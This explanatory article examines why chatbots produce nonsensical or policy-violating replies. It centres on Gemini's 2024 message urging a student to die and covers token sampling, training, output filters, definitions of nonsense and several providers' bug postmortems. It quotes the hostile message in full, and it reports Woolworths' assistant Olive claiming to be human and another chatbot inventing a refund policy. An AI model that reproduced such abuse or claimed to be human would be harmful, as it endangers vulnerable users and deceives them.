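# Why language models produce nonsensical or policy-violating replies, and what the phrase "nonsensical response" explains

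## The 2024 Gemini message and how a chatbot produces a reply

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Other software picks one piece, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are chatbots that run on such models. Their developers have trained the models further to answer questions and to follow instructions and published rules about what not to write. This usually works, but occasionally a chatbot produces text that has no meaning, or text that is clear but breaks the developer's rules.

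In November 2024, Gemini told a student who was doing his homework to die. Google said publicly that large language models "can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses". How much that phrase explains depends on what the conversation contained and on how a chatbot turns a user's prompt into a reply.

### The conversation

Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was working through questions about older adults with his sister Sumedha next to him, according to the siblings' interviews in CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*. (An earlier version of the article described him as a "grad student", a later one as a "college student".) Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that Sumedha posted screenshots on Reddit under the title "Gemini told my brother to DIE", along with a link to the conversation. Gemini users can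 publish a conversation at a public address on Google's site. A saved copy of this one, Gemini's *Challenges and Solutions for Aging Adults* (2024), has a publication date of 13 November 2024. That is when the conversation was shared, so the message could be a little older.

The shared conversation contains twenty prompts. Reddy first asked why older people struggle to stretch their income after retirement and what social workers can do about it, and he pasted in several paragraphs for Gemini to use. For a while, he mostly asked Gemini to revise its own answers by putting them in paragraph form, adding more material, and including the terms micro, mezzo and macro (social work's words for the individual, group and societal levels). He then sent quiz questions, with their numbering and answer options still attached, among ordinary study questions about self-esteem, memory and attention.

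Nineteen of the replies are typical of a homework helper in 2024, including the mistakes. When Reddy asked for an example of psychological or emotional abuse, Gemini wrongly chose the option about using an older person's money for the caregiver's benefit instead of the one about harassment and threats. Nine prompts later it gave the money option again, this time correctly, as an example of financial abuse. The tone stayed polite in these replies, but the subject was often grim. Four of the quiz items were about kinds of elder abuse, so phrases about hitting, blackmail and untended wounds entered the conversation several times.

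The twentieth prompt is a messy paste of two true-or-false questions. The first is a statement that nearly 10 million children in the United States live in grandparent-headed households, and that around 20% of them have no parent living there. It is followed by the label "Question 15 options:", the words "True" and "False" run together, the heading of question 16, the word "Listen" and a stretch of blank lines. The second is a statement that people's social networks begin to expand as they age, followed by its own "TrueFalse". Reddy added no instructions, and nothing visible in the prompt invites hostility.

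Gemini's reply is sixty words long and answers neither question. It opens, "This is for you, human. You and only you." The next sentence is "You are not special, you are not important, and you are not needed." Five similar sentences then describe the reader as a waste, a burden, a drain, a blight and "a stain on the universe". The last two lines are "Please die." and "Please."

Some of these details are better supported than others. The wording of the message is very well supported, since it was on Google's own site and Google never disputed it. Killian, in *Google Gemini Goes Evil, Tells Student ‘You’re A Burden, Please Die’*, noted that the link still worked when he wrote. The last prompt also has independent support. In the comments under Slashdot's *Google AI Gemini Threatens College Student* (2024), readers who had opened the link quoted both quiz statements and argued about the word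 "Listen". Press reports tended to simplify the prompt. Vice, for instance, mentioned only a true-or-false question about grandparents, so someone who read only the news would not learn how odd the input looked.

The claim that Reddy did nothing to provoke the reply rests on his own statement to CBS News. CBS asked Google whether someone could manipulate Gemini into such a reply, but Google did not answer. Some Slashdot readers suspected a prank, or a spoken instruction that the transcript shows only as "Listen". Others pointed out that Google keeps its users' conversations and could have said so if there had been either. "Listen" could equally be the label of a read-aloud button on the quiz page, copied by accident. The public record is not enough to settle this. One reader thought, but was not sure, that users can choose to share only part of a conversation. If so, the twenty prompts might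 not be all of it.

### Google's statements

Google made at least two differently worded statements about the incident. In one, it told CBS News that language models sometimes give "non-sensical" responses and this was an example, that the response "violated our policies", and that it had "taken action to prevent similar outputs from occurring". Sky News received the same statement, according to Windows Central's *You are a stain on the universe. Please die*, and a spokesperson also gave it to Fox.

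Google's other statement, given to Information Age, does not contain the word "non-sensical". Google said that it took such issues seriously, that the reply broke its guidelines, and that this "appears to be an isolated incident, specific to this conversation". It was therefore working to disable "further sharing or continuation of this conversation" while it investigated further. Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'* attributes nearly identical wording to a Google post on X, and adds that the company was trying to identify the root cause.

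Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot tells user to 'please die'* adds the result of the investigation. According to Google, the incident was isolated and did not point to a systemic problem, but the company could not rule out a malicious attempt to elicit an inappropriate response. Fox paraphrased both points, so Google's exact wording is unknown. The two points are somewhat hard to reconcile, because a company that has traced a reply to its cause would normally know whether somebody had engineered it.

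Some people questioned at the time whether the incident was "isolated." PPC Land reported posts on X showing other hostile replies from Gemini. The users said that spaces at the end of a prompt seemed to make such replies more likely, and that the replies stopped after they waited a while or switched accounts. These are screenshots from social media and deserve little weight until somebody reproduces the replies. At least one of the users seems to have been continuing an existing conversation. If that conversation was Reddy's, this would fit Google's description of the problem as "specific to this conversation" fairly well.

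None of these statements gives a cause. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, has an entry titled *Google's Gemini Allegedly Generates Threatening Response in Routine Query*. In July 2026 the entry was still based on two news reports and gave no cause either. *An overview of the Gemini app*, by Google executives Manyika and Hsiao, is the company's general account of the product. In August 2026 the page was still online, still dated 25 July 2024, and did not mention the incident. Google may have explained the incident somewhere less obvious.

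PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells user trying to get help with their homework* describes members of a Reddit forum asking Gemini to explain the message. Gemini offered "a temporary glitch or error in the AI's processing" as the explanation. This reply is not evidence of the cause, because a model has no log of its past computations to consult. It answers questions about them as it answers any other question, by producing likely text. Google's help page *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* warns that Gemini can misrepresent how it works.

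Google had used the disputed word "nonsensical" before. In the July 2024 overview, Manyika and Hsiao wrote that users had challenged Gemini with prompts ranging "from the philosophical to the nonsensical", and that some answers had been "equally nonsensical or not aligned with our stated approach". Google's rules for the chatbot were also public by then, and Axios' *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot* (2024) covered them that month. Under Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, Gemini should not make malicious attacks on people or produce bullying or threats. Google acknowledges in the same document that breaches may happen because language models "are probabilistic", which describes how they produce replies.

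### From a prompt to the next word

A model reads and produces text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. In current models, that list has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A common word is usually one token, while a rare name may need several. Blank lines, stray labels and accidents such as "TrueFalse" also become tokens, and nothing marks them as text that a human reader would skip.

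The model itself is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers in it, called weights. Its input is a sequence of tokens. Its output is one score for every token on the list, and a high score means that the token would fit well as the next one. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens on the list, and T is a setting called the temperature. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because exponentials are always positive, no token on the list gets a probability of zero at this stage, however badly it fits.

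Manyika and Hsiao illustrate the next step with the phrase "peanut butter and", which "jelly" should continue more often than "shoelace", with "banana" as a less probable but reasonable choice. Suppose that these three were the only tokens and that the model gave them scores of 5, 3 and −2 (the numbers are invented). The temperature then matters a good deal:

| Next word | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
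|---|---|---|---|---|
| jelly | 5 | 98.2% | 88.0% | 71.5% |
| banana | 3 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 26.3% |
| shoelace | −2 | 0.00008% | 0.08% | 2.2% |

The software could take the top token every time. Google's executives write that this leads to less creative responses, so chatbots normally use sampling, choosing each next token at random according to the probabilities. At a temperature of 1, "shoelace" would be chosen about once in 1,250 tries, and at a temperature of 2 about once in 46.

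To exclude the many unlikely tokens that would be bad choices, many systems add top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p. With p at 0.95 and the temperature at 1, "jelly" and "banana" together reach 99.9%, so the software keeps only those two, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and never picks "shoelace". The overview doesn't give a temperature or a threshold for the Gemini app.

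After the draw, the software appends the chosen token to the input and the whole calculation runs again. In Google's *Gemini Apps FAQ* the company describes the same loop: the model predicts words from the prompt and from the text it has generated so far. If c stands for everything in the input before the reply starts, the probability of a complete reply of n tokens is a product:

P(reply) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

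The vertical bar means "given". The loop ends when the draw lands on a special token that marks the end of the reply.

A sixty-word message therefore took at least sixty draws, plus more for punctuation. Each draw depends heavily on the earlier ones. Once "You are a burden on society." is in the input, another sentence with the same structure is likely to follow, because people write such passages that way. Most of the improbability of a hostile reply to a homework question is therefore in its opening words.

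### Where the scores come from

Training sets the weights. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. The training program gives the model a passage, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the next word was "jelly" and the model gave it a probability of 88%, the penalty is 0.13. If the next word was "shoelace" and the model gave it 0.08%, the penalty is 7.1. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous number of passages.

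At this stage, the model is trained only to predict text. A collection drawn from public sources contains insults, villains' speeches and threats along with recipes and textbooks, and a model that predicts it well has to be able to continue all of them. Manyika and Hsiao write that Google filters the collection for quality and removes content "likely to produce policy-violating outputs". At this scale, a filter can reduce the amount of such material but is very unlikely to remove all of it. The two executives also caution that Gemini may produce replies that seem to express emotions such as love or sadness, since it has trained on the language people use for them. That language also includes expressions of contempt, so Gemini could produce replies that seem contemptuous.

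A model fresh from pretraining is a poor assistant. Given a quiz question, it may continue with another quiz question. Developers then fine-tune it on good answers to sample prompts, which experts write themselves or review after a model has drafted them. Fine-tuning uses the same kind of penalty as pretraining, and the model learns to give high probability to text that looks like a helpful reply.

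Then comes training by rewards. People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. In the usual formulation it gives each reply a number r, and the predicted chance that people prefer reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

so that equal numbers mean even odds and a lead of 2 means about 88%. The chatbot's model now writes replies, the reward model grades them, and a training program shifts the weights towards higher grades. Most versions also penalise the model for drifting too far from where it started, since otherwise it tends to find strange text that the reward model happens to grade highly. According to Manyika and Hsiao, some of the comparison data is offensive on purpose, to teach the model what to avoid.

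Safety training is the part of this later work that makes harmful replies less likely, whether through examples or rewards. It includes refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Often the model has to learn more than whether to answer or refuse. Google's account of its approach to Gemini gives the example of a user who asks how to do the Tide Pod challenge, a dangerous internet dare involving laundry detergent. Google says Gemini should explain the challenge and its risks in general terms, without giving detailed instructions.

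This training can make an abusive sentence extremely unlikely after the kinds of conversation it covered, but it does not remove the model's ability to write one. A model that could not represent abuse at all would have been of little use for Reddy's coursework.

### What surrounds the model

By the time a user types anything, training is over and the model's weights are fixed. The model keeps no memory between replies. Its twentieth reply can depend on the earlier nineteen exchanges only because the software that runs the model feeds them in again. This software typically places a system prompt before the conversation, which the user does not see and which sets out the provider's rules and the chatbot's role. Markers separate the provider's text, the user's turns and the chatbot's turns, but the model receives them all as one long sequence of tokens. Gemini may also fetch material from Google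 Search or other services and add it to the sequence.

According to Manyika and Hsiao, Gemini then drafts several versions of its reply and runs a safety check on each against the policy guidelines. It ranks the drafts that pass by quality and shows the highest scorer. Google's *Use Gemini Apps* explains that, for some prompts, a user could open the other drafts of the latest response. The shared copy of Reddy's conversation preserves only one draft.

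The safety check is an output filter, a separate program that can block a finished or partial reply. A typical filter estimates the probability that the text belongs to a category such as harassment, and blocks it when the estimate passes a threshold. Google offers outside developers such filters for toxic language and hate speech. The threshold is hard to set, because a filter that blocked every mention of hitting or intimidation would have blocked much of the elder-abuse quiz that Gemini answered without trouble.

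### Where something could have gone wrong

Tom's Guide relayed guesses that the cause was a misreading of the user's input, a failure of content filtering or an anomaly in the training data. These faults would occur at three different steps, and there are other possible causes.

If the Gemini app worked in November as Google had described it in July, the message passed a safety check and then ranked highest among the candidate replies. The safety filter may have classified the text as harmless, failed to run, or used a threshold too lenient to catch a message with no slur or explicit threat of violence. The ranking program then either scored the message above an ordinary true-or-false answer, which would be a remarkable error, or had no ordinary answer left to compare it with.

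The model drafted the message, and the checks that followed failed to stop it. At least two things therefore went wrong, and each needs its own explanation.

There are roughly two possibilities for how the model generated the message. The hostile opening may have had a low probability, in which case sampling picked a rare token and the rest of the message followed from it. Otherwise, something in the input or the weights had raised its probability. The input could have done so through the odd structure of the last prompt, the accumulated talk of abuse, something in the system prompt or in fetched material, or an instruction that the shared copy does not show. The problem could also have been in the weights, because the fine-tuning examples contained nothing like this conversation, because the reward model had scored some related kind of text too highly, or because refusal training had concentrated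 on harmful requests and this one was harmless.

A fault in the serving software could also be the cause, even when the model itself works correctly. Such a fault can corrupt the scores, apply the wrong sampling settings, garble the conversation before it reaches the model, or deliver text from another user's session.

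## What "nonsensical" and "policy-violating" mean

Google called Gemini's message both "non-sensical" and a violation of its policies. The Reddy siblings objected to "non-sensical". CBS News reported that they thought the message was more serious, because it could have put a lonely reader who was already thinking of self-harm "over the edge". Google and the siblings may have agreed about the facts. People call a text nonsensical for at least four reasons, and only some of them suggest that the text is harmless.

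### Four senses of "nonsensical"

The narrowest sense of "nonsensical" is gibberish, text with no recoverable meaning at the level of words or sentences. A competent reader can't paraphrase it or translate it into another language. *How to understand 'nonsense'* (Wawrzyniak, 2024) gives examples based on Baier's 1967 classification. "On if package stool lies" consists of familiar words in an order that English grammar doesn't allow. "Gaborant rores trossgrols" imitates English grammar, but its words belong to no language. Neither can be paraphrased. "Mark is gonic" is a milder case, since a reader can at least tell that it describes somebody called Mark.

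A non sequitur is an intelligible reply that does not answer or follow from what was said. If a student asks whether a statement is true and receives a good recipe for soup, a reader can see the fault only by comparing the recipe with the question. A reply that doesn't answer the question is not always a non sequitur, because a chatbot that asks which of two statements the student means is still responding to the prompt.

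People also say "nonsense" about claims that they understand but believe to be false. Philosophers tend to keep nonsense and falsehood apart, and Glock (2015), in *Nonsense Made Intelligible*, writes that this contrast was pivotal in the rise of analytic philosophy. A chatbot's reply can be clear and relevant but false. In 2022, for example, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for a bereavement refund later, according to an article from The Conversation in Mint, but the airline had no such policy. "Nonsensical" comes to mind more readily when the falsehood is obvious, as when Google's AI, according to CBS, advised eating at least one small rock a day for vitamins and minerals.

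Finally, a text can be intelligible but shockingly out of place, meaning that the same words would make sense in another setting. Ordinary sentences can depend on setting too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* gives the example "That is green", which is unremarkable when the speaker means a pen and very odd when the speaker means the number two. An out-of-place reply can still answer the question. If Gemini had written "True, you worthless fool", it would have answered a true-or-false question, but the insult would have been bizarre.

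A reply can be nonsensical in several of these senses at once. It is best to try the paraphrase test first, because people can't check whether a text is true, or think of a setting it would suit, if they can't tell what it means.

Category mistakes, such as "The square root of three is tasty", are hard to classify as either nonsensical or false. They attribute to something a property that things of its kind don't seem able to have. They are grammatical and use familiar words, yet many linguists and philosophers consider them meaningless. Others think they are plainly false. One argument for this, which Wawrzyniak attributes to the philosopher Magidor, is that people can translate these sentences into other languages. A translation has to preserve meaning, so the original must have had one. Opponents reply that a predicate like "is tasty" only makes sense when applied to certain kinds of things,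 and that numbers are not among them. If they are right, passing the paraphrase test requires being able to explain what the sentence claims, and a word-for-word translation is not enough.

### How "hallucination" mixes the senses

In AI research, "nonsensical" often appears in definitions of hallucination, the usual name for a model's confident falsehoods. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". In summarisation, the source is the text to be summarised, and in dialogue it is the earlier conversation, supplied background knowledge, or both.

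The "or" suggests two separate faults, but in the same passage Ji and colleagues write that hallucinated text seems fluent and natural "despite being unfaithful and nonsensical". Fluent, natural text is not gibberish, so "nonsensical" must mean something else here. Two of their examples support this reading because they are easy to understand. In one, a summary gives 2021 as the year when US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine, while the source gives 2019. In the other, a chatbot names "Roger Nadal", a blend of two real players, as its favourite tennis player. Ji and colleagues use a different word, "degeneration", for output that is bland, incoherent or stuck in a loop.

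This usage makes it easy to switch senses without noticing. An engineer who has read such definitions may call a fluent reply nonsensical because nothing in the source supports it. A newspaper reader is more likely to imagine garbled text or a harmless absurdity. The CBS article follows the Gemini message with the advice about eating rocks and then with ChatGPT's hallucinations, although only the Gemini message was an attack on the reader. Google is more careful in its help page for Gemini users, which warns of "inaccurate, offensive, or inappropriate" information. These are different faults, and a reply can have any one of them without the others.

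### What counts as a policy violation

A policy-violating reply is one that breaks the provider's published rules for the model. Whether a reply violates policy therefore depends on whose rules apply, and often on what the user asked for.

Google's guidelines for the Gemini app have six headings: threats to child safety, dangerous activities, violence and gore, harmful factual inaccuracies, harassment (with incitement and discrimination), and sexually explicit material. The examples under the harassment rule include calls to kill individuals. Under the rule on dangerous activities, Gemini should not encourage activities that would cause real-world harm, for example by giving instructions for suicide. The message to Reddy plainly broke the harassment rule. It arguably also broke the rule on dangerous activities because it urged him to die, though it gave no instructions.

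The list has no rule against gibberish or irrelevant answers. It prohibits mistakes only if they could significantly harm somebody's health, safety or finances. Gemini would probably break this rule if it recommended eating rocks, but it didn't break it by choosing the wrong option in Reddy's quiz on elder abuse.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives each rule a level of authority that determines who can override it. The rule against gratuitous abuse is at the "user" level, so a user can lift it by asking. In one example, a short, balding computer science professor asks the model to roast him. The model should comply, and OpenAI labels a refusal as the violation. The rule against encouraging self-harm is at the "root" level, so neither users nor outside developers can override it. Under these rules, Reddy could have asked for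 the insults in Gemini's message, but he could not have authorised real encouragement to die.

The same output can therefore be acceptable to one provider and embarrassing to another. The Mint article also describes how a frustrated customer got the delivery firm DPD's chatbot to swear in January 2024, after which the firm disabled it. Under the Model Spec, a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to set aside the guideline against swearing. The rules also change over time. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for users aged 13 to 17 two months after the October version, so whether a reply to a teenager breaks the rules can depend on its date.

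### Rules as targets

Published rules describe how a provider wants its model to behave. Developers can use them in training and filtering, but the model can still produce text that breaks them. The softmax leaves some probability even for tokens that would begin a threat, and top-p sampling removes improbable tokens whether or not they would break a rule. Rules in the system prompt only shift the probabilities, as other input text does.

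Providers are fairly open about this. Google writes that it "aspires" to have Gemini avoid problematic outputs and that making it adhere to the guidelines is "tricky". A copy of the guidelines saved in September 2024, two months before the incident, already contained the word "aspire". In the current version, Google specifically mentions challenging prompts when it warns about breaches. Reddy's last prompt was untidy, but it was not challenging in the sense of testing the limits.

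*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls OpenAI's Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation". OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour somewhere between the present and three months ahead, so a model's training may lag behind the text. OpenAI gives three more reasons why its models do not fully follow the Spec. Training sometimes accidentally teaches behaviour that conflicts with it, and no training process can cover every situation that comes up in use. A model can also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, and may then behave differently in new situations.

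All of these reasons except the first, which is about the age of the rules, could apply to a rule that has been in place for years, such as one against telling users to die. A provider that reports a policy violation has compared the reply with the target, but that comparison alone doesn't show which of these problems caused the violation.

### Crossing the two ideas

Whether a text is nonsensical and whether it violates a policy are separate questions. The table uses "nonsensical" in the strict sense of gibberish because that gives the sharpest contrast. The two intelligible examples are from the Model Spec, where a user complains that he hates his coworker for typing so slowly. The other two are invented replies to a quiz question, one of which uses Baier's kind of word string.

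| | Within the provider's rules | Violates the provider's rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Intelligible** | A sympathetic remark that slow typing sounds frustrating (OpenAI) | An unrequested sarcastic joke about the coworker's intelligence (OpenAI) |
| **Gibberish** | "On if package stool lies" (under Google's guidelines) | A jumble of unconnected words that includes a racial slur (under OpenAI's rule against hateful content) |

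Examples for the bottom right cell are hard to find because most rules are about what a text means. Gibberish can usually break them only if some fragment, such as a slur, keeps its meaning. A meaningless message could not have been a malicious attack or bullying, so if Gemini's message violated the harassment policy, it was not gibberish, and Google must have meant something else by "non-sensical."

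### The Gemini message under the four tests

The message clearly passes the paraphrase test, since it is easy to restate: you are worthless, you cost the world more than you contribute, and I want you to die. Its sentences are grammatical, address the reader as "you" throughout, and stick to one theme. Taken literally, "You are a stain on the universe" is close to a category mistake, since a person can't be a stain, but readers understand the metaphor at once.

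The message also fails to answer either quiz question. Some of its words, such as "burden" and "resources", would fit a discussion of the costs of ageing, but the connection is loose at best.

Truth is a less useful test here. "Please die" is a request, which cannot be true or false, and most of the other sentences are insults. The claim that Reddy was a waste of time and resources can reasonably be called false, but its falsity was not what upset him. The other-setting test is more informative, because a screenwriter could give these lines to a hostile robot unchanged and the audience would easily follow them. The message was intelligible, but it was a shocking non sequitur and a policy violation.

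A tirade in reply to a true-or-false question can still fairly be called nonsense, because it doesn't work as an answer. Wawrzyniak partly supports this view, arguing that only particular uses of sentences are nonsensical, not the sentences themselves. "Caesar is a prime number" makes no sense in a discussion of Caesar's achievements, but in a conversation about the ages of rulers it could mean that he lived for a prime number of years. Baier's classification also includes well-formed sentences used in unsuitable contexts, such as "London is south-east of here" said at the North Pole.

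Usage in AI research supports the same reading. Ji and colleagues report that most machine translation researchers count an output as a hallucination when it is completely disconnected from the source text. For a chatbot, the source includes the earlier conversation, and nothing in the visible conversation supported the claim that Reddy was a burden on society. But this definition is very broad. It would also cover a wish that he enjoy his weekend, since nothing in the conversation supported that either. Ji and colleagues note that researchers tolerate more unsupported content in dialogue because they also want chatbots to be engaging.

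Wawrzyniak's own criterion also limits how far his argument can help Google. He considers an utterance nonsensical when it performs no speech act, such as asserting, asking or insulting. Gemini's message failed as an answer, but it worked as an insult, which is a speech act. If a computer program cannot really insult anybody, then it cannot really answer questions either, and the nineteen ordinary replies would also be nonsense by this criterion.

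Google's word "nonsensical" is defensible if it means that the reply made no sense as an answer to the prompt. But anyone who read the conversation could already see that, and the word does not explain why the model produced the reply.

### Olive's mother

A person can also write a reply that looks like the typical output of a confused language model. In February 2026, customers of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths complained about Olive, the automated assistant that answers many of its support calls. RNZ's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026) quotes a caller who gave Olive a date of birth and then heard it ramble "about how its mother was born in the same year". Another caller described attempts at banter, talk about relatives and fake typing sounds. A user on X reported that Olive had told their mother it was a real person and talked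 about memories of its own mother's "angry voice".

The remark about the year of birth is easy to paraphrase and loosely connected to what the caller had just said, but it does not help with a grocery order. It is also false, since Olive has no mother. Nobody would have found the same remark strange from a human shop assistant. A language model trained on human conversation could plausibly produce it, so it was natural for listeners to suspect a hallucination.

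Woolworths instead attributed the remarks to intentional scripting, not AI hallucination, according to Wilson, who writes the Australian technology newsletter The Sizzle. A team member had written several responses about birthdays years earlier to make Olive more personal, and the company had now removed them. Olive has existed in various versions since 2018 and still uses pre-programmed scripts for some replies. eNCA's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* adds that a spokesperson confirmed to the news agency AFP that a human employee had written the birthday lines. In the statement printed in Mediaweek's *Woolworths reins in AI helper 'Olive' after unhinged 'mother' chats*, the company said that many customers had commented favourably on Olive's personality.

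The Mint article suggests that when a caller gave something that looked like a birthdate, the system probably picked a matching "fun fact" from an old decision tree, a set of fixed if-then rules. The writer inferred this from the company's comments, but it fits the reports quite well. More than one caller heard a remark about a relative born in the same year, at the same point in the call. Fixed lines would produce this pattern, although a model given similar input could also repeat itself.

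Woolworths explained only the responses about birthdays, not the "angry voice" or the claim to be a real person. Reports of both come from one social media post about somebody else's phone call. The public statements do not establish whether the person misremembered the call, Olive had other old scripts, or a language model generated unscripted replies.

Olive also had faults that the birthday scripts cannot explain. In an article published by the University of Sydney (2026), the writer asked Olive for the price of a product. Olive checked whether the item was in stock and explained the pickup fees, a mild non sequitur. In testing, Olive also gave wrong prices for basic items. The writer's explanation was that a language model does not know current prices unless the company connects it to a live database, and that a weak connection can lead to outdated prices. If this is right, Olive's false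 prices came from its language model, while at least some of its false family history came from an employee, yet the truth test gives the same result for both.

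## Gibberish from software faults, repetition and unfamiliar tokens

Gemini's message to Reddy was easy to understand, but chatbots also produce real gibberish, and in a few cases their developers have published the cause. These cases help in judging Google's statement because they show how different faults affect a reply. Some of the faults were in the programs and hardware that run a trained model and return its replies, while others are in the model itself and appear even when every machine works correctly.

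### Wrong numbers at OpenAI

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT gave users strings of words that made no sense. OpenAI said on its status page that an optimisation had introduced a bug in how the model processed language. A model handles each token as a number, and the bug was in the step that chooses these numbers. The system chose "slightly wrong numbers", so the words did not fit together.

Even a slightly wrong token number can produce an unrelated word, because tokens with neighbouring numbers usually have unrelated meanings. If "jelly" were token 40,112, token 40,113 could be part of a surname or a piece of computer code.

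OpenAI's more technical explanation was that "inference kernels produced incorrect results when used in certain GPU configurations". Inference means running a trained model, a GPU is a chip that does most of the arithmetic, and a kernel is a small program that runs on it. OpenAI therefore attributed the fault to calculations on some of its machines, not to the model's weights. It did not say which configurations were faulty, or whether the kernels corrupted the scores used to choose each token or the token number after it was chosen. Either error could turn a normal answer into gibberish. OpenAI released a fix and confirmed that the problem was resolved.

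### Anthropic's three bugs

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is much more detailed and describes three separate bugs that made Claude's replies worse between August and early September 2025. (A postmortem is a provider's written account of what caused an incident and how the provider repaired it.) The bugs overlapped, and each produced different symptoms on different machines, so users' complaints did not point to a single cause.

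One bug, a routing error, began on 5 August to send some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version with room for a million tokens of input. It initially affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing unintentionally raised the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The routing was "sticky", so a user's later messages tended to go to the same wrong server, and the bug affected some people much more than others. Anthropic describes these replies as degraded, not as gibberish, and does not explain why servers configured for long inputs handled short ones worse.

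Another bug did produce bits of gibberish. On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers, which run on chips designed by Google. An optimisation meant to save time then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should hardly ever appear. English replies could contain Thai or Chinese characters, such as a Thai greeting in the middle of a sentence, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. The bug affected Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for four days, and Sonnet 4 until Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

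The remaining bug could make the software overlook the most likely token. In December 2024, engineers noticed that this token sometimes disappeared at a temperature of zero, where the software should always choose it. The cause was a rounding mismatch. Claude computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, which keeps only two or three significant digits, but the compiler, the program that translates code for the chip, converted some steps to a 32-bit format for speed. As a hypothetical example, a probability of 0.4305 becomes about 0.4297 in the 16-bit format. If one step finds that the highest probability is 0.4305, and another step then searches the rounded values for a token that reaches it, the search finds nothing.

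The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both 25 and 26 August), they fixed the rounding problem itself and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in "approximate top-k", a fast method for finding the most likely tokens. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes. A batch is a group of requests that a server processes together, so the quality of a user's reply could depend partly on how many other requests the server was handling.

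Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it may have affected some replies from Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The bug was hard to find because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic's usual tests also missed the degradation users were reporting, partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes".

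Faults can also occur outside the model's arithmetic, in the product built around it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* covers three product changes in spring 2026 that made Claude Code seem forgetful or less capable, although the model's weights had not changed.

### One set of scores, two errors

Manyika and Hsiao's peanut butter example, with one word added, shows the effect of such errors. Suppose that after "peanut butter and" a model gives "jelly" a score of 5, "banana" 3, "honey" 1 and "shoelace" −2. At a temperature of 1, the softmax turns these scores into the probabilities in the third column. The last two columns show what happens if the software loses the most likely token, or if a fault adds 7 to the score of the least likely one.

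| Next word | Score | Correct | "jelly" dropped | 7 added to "shoelace" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jelly | 5 | 86.6% | – | 46.4% |
| banana | 3 | 11.7% | 87.6% | 6.3% |
| honey | 1 | 1.6% | 11.8% | 0.9% |
| shoelace | −2 | 0.08% | 0.6% | 46.4% |

When the software works correctly, top-p sampling removes "shoelace". Anthropic typically sets the threshold at 0.99 or 0.999. "Jelly" and "banana" together reach only 98.3%, so the software also keeps "honey", which brings the total to 99.92% and meets either threshold.

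If the software loses "jelly", it usually picks "banana", which is good enough that a reader wouldn't notice the fault. The damage is greater where only one continuation is right. Every alternative to "America" is poor after "the United States of", and the second choice after an opening bracket in code may stop the program from running. Dropping the most likely token can also let in words that the threshold used to exclude. With "jelly" gone, "banana" and "honey" together make up 99.4%, so if the threshold is 99.9%, the software has to keep "shoelace" as well.

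Adding 7 to the score of "shoelace" makes it exactly as likely as "jelly". Top-p sampling would not remove "shoelace", because it keeps the most likely words until their combined probability reaches a threshold. "Jelly", "shoelace" and "banana" together reach 99.1%, so a threshold of 99% would keep "shoelace" and remove "honey", even though "honey" was a reasonable choice.

How bad the text looks depends on how often the error occurs. If a similar error occurred at every token, the reply would be word salad, because nearly half of the words would be wrong and the chance of ten correct words in a row would be about 0.2%. If it occurred at one token in 500, about a quarter of 300-token replies would contain a stray word and the rest would read normally. The Thai greeting in an English reply looks like the rarer kind of error, and ChatGPT's output in February 2024 looks like the more frequent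 kind.

Wrong tokens also become part of the input. A good model usually returns to the subject after a single stray word, because the rest of the conversation still makes sense. But a whole paragraph of gibberish makes more gibberish a reasonable prediction, so it may continue for a while even if the original fault has stopped.

### Grok in August 2026

On 19 August 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began to report replies of unconnected words. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) describes a user who asked for a PDF and got several paragraphs of unrelated words, beginning "match it without and your they". The fault mainly affected Grok Lite on the web, while Grok's account on X worked normally. TecnoAndroid's *Grok impazzisce sul web* adds that the mobile apps seemed unaffected, that replies usually started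 sensibly and then broke down, and that the reports stopped that Friday.

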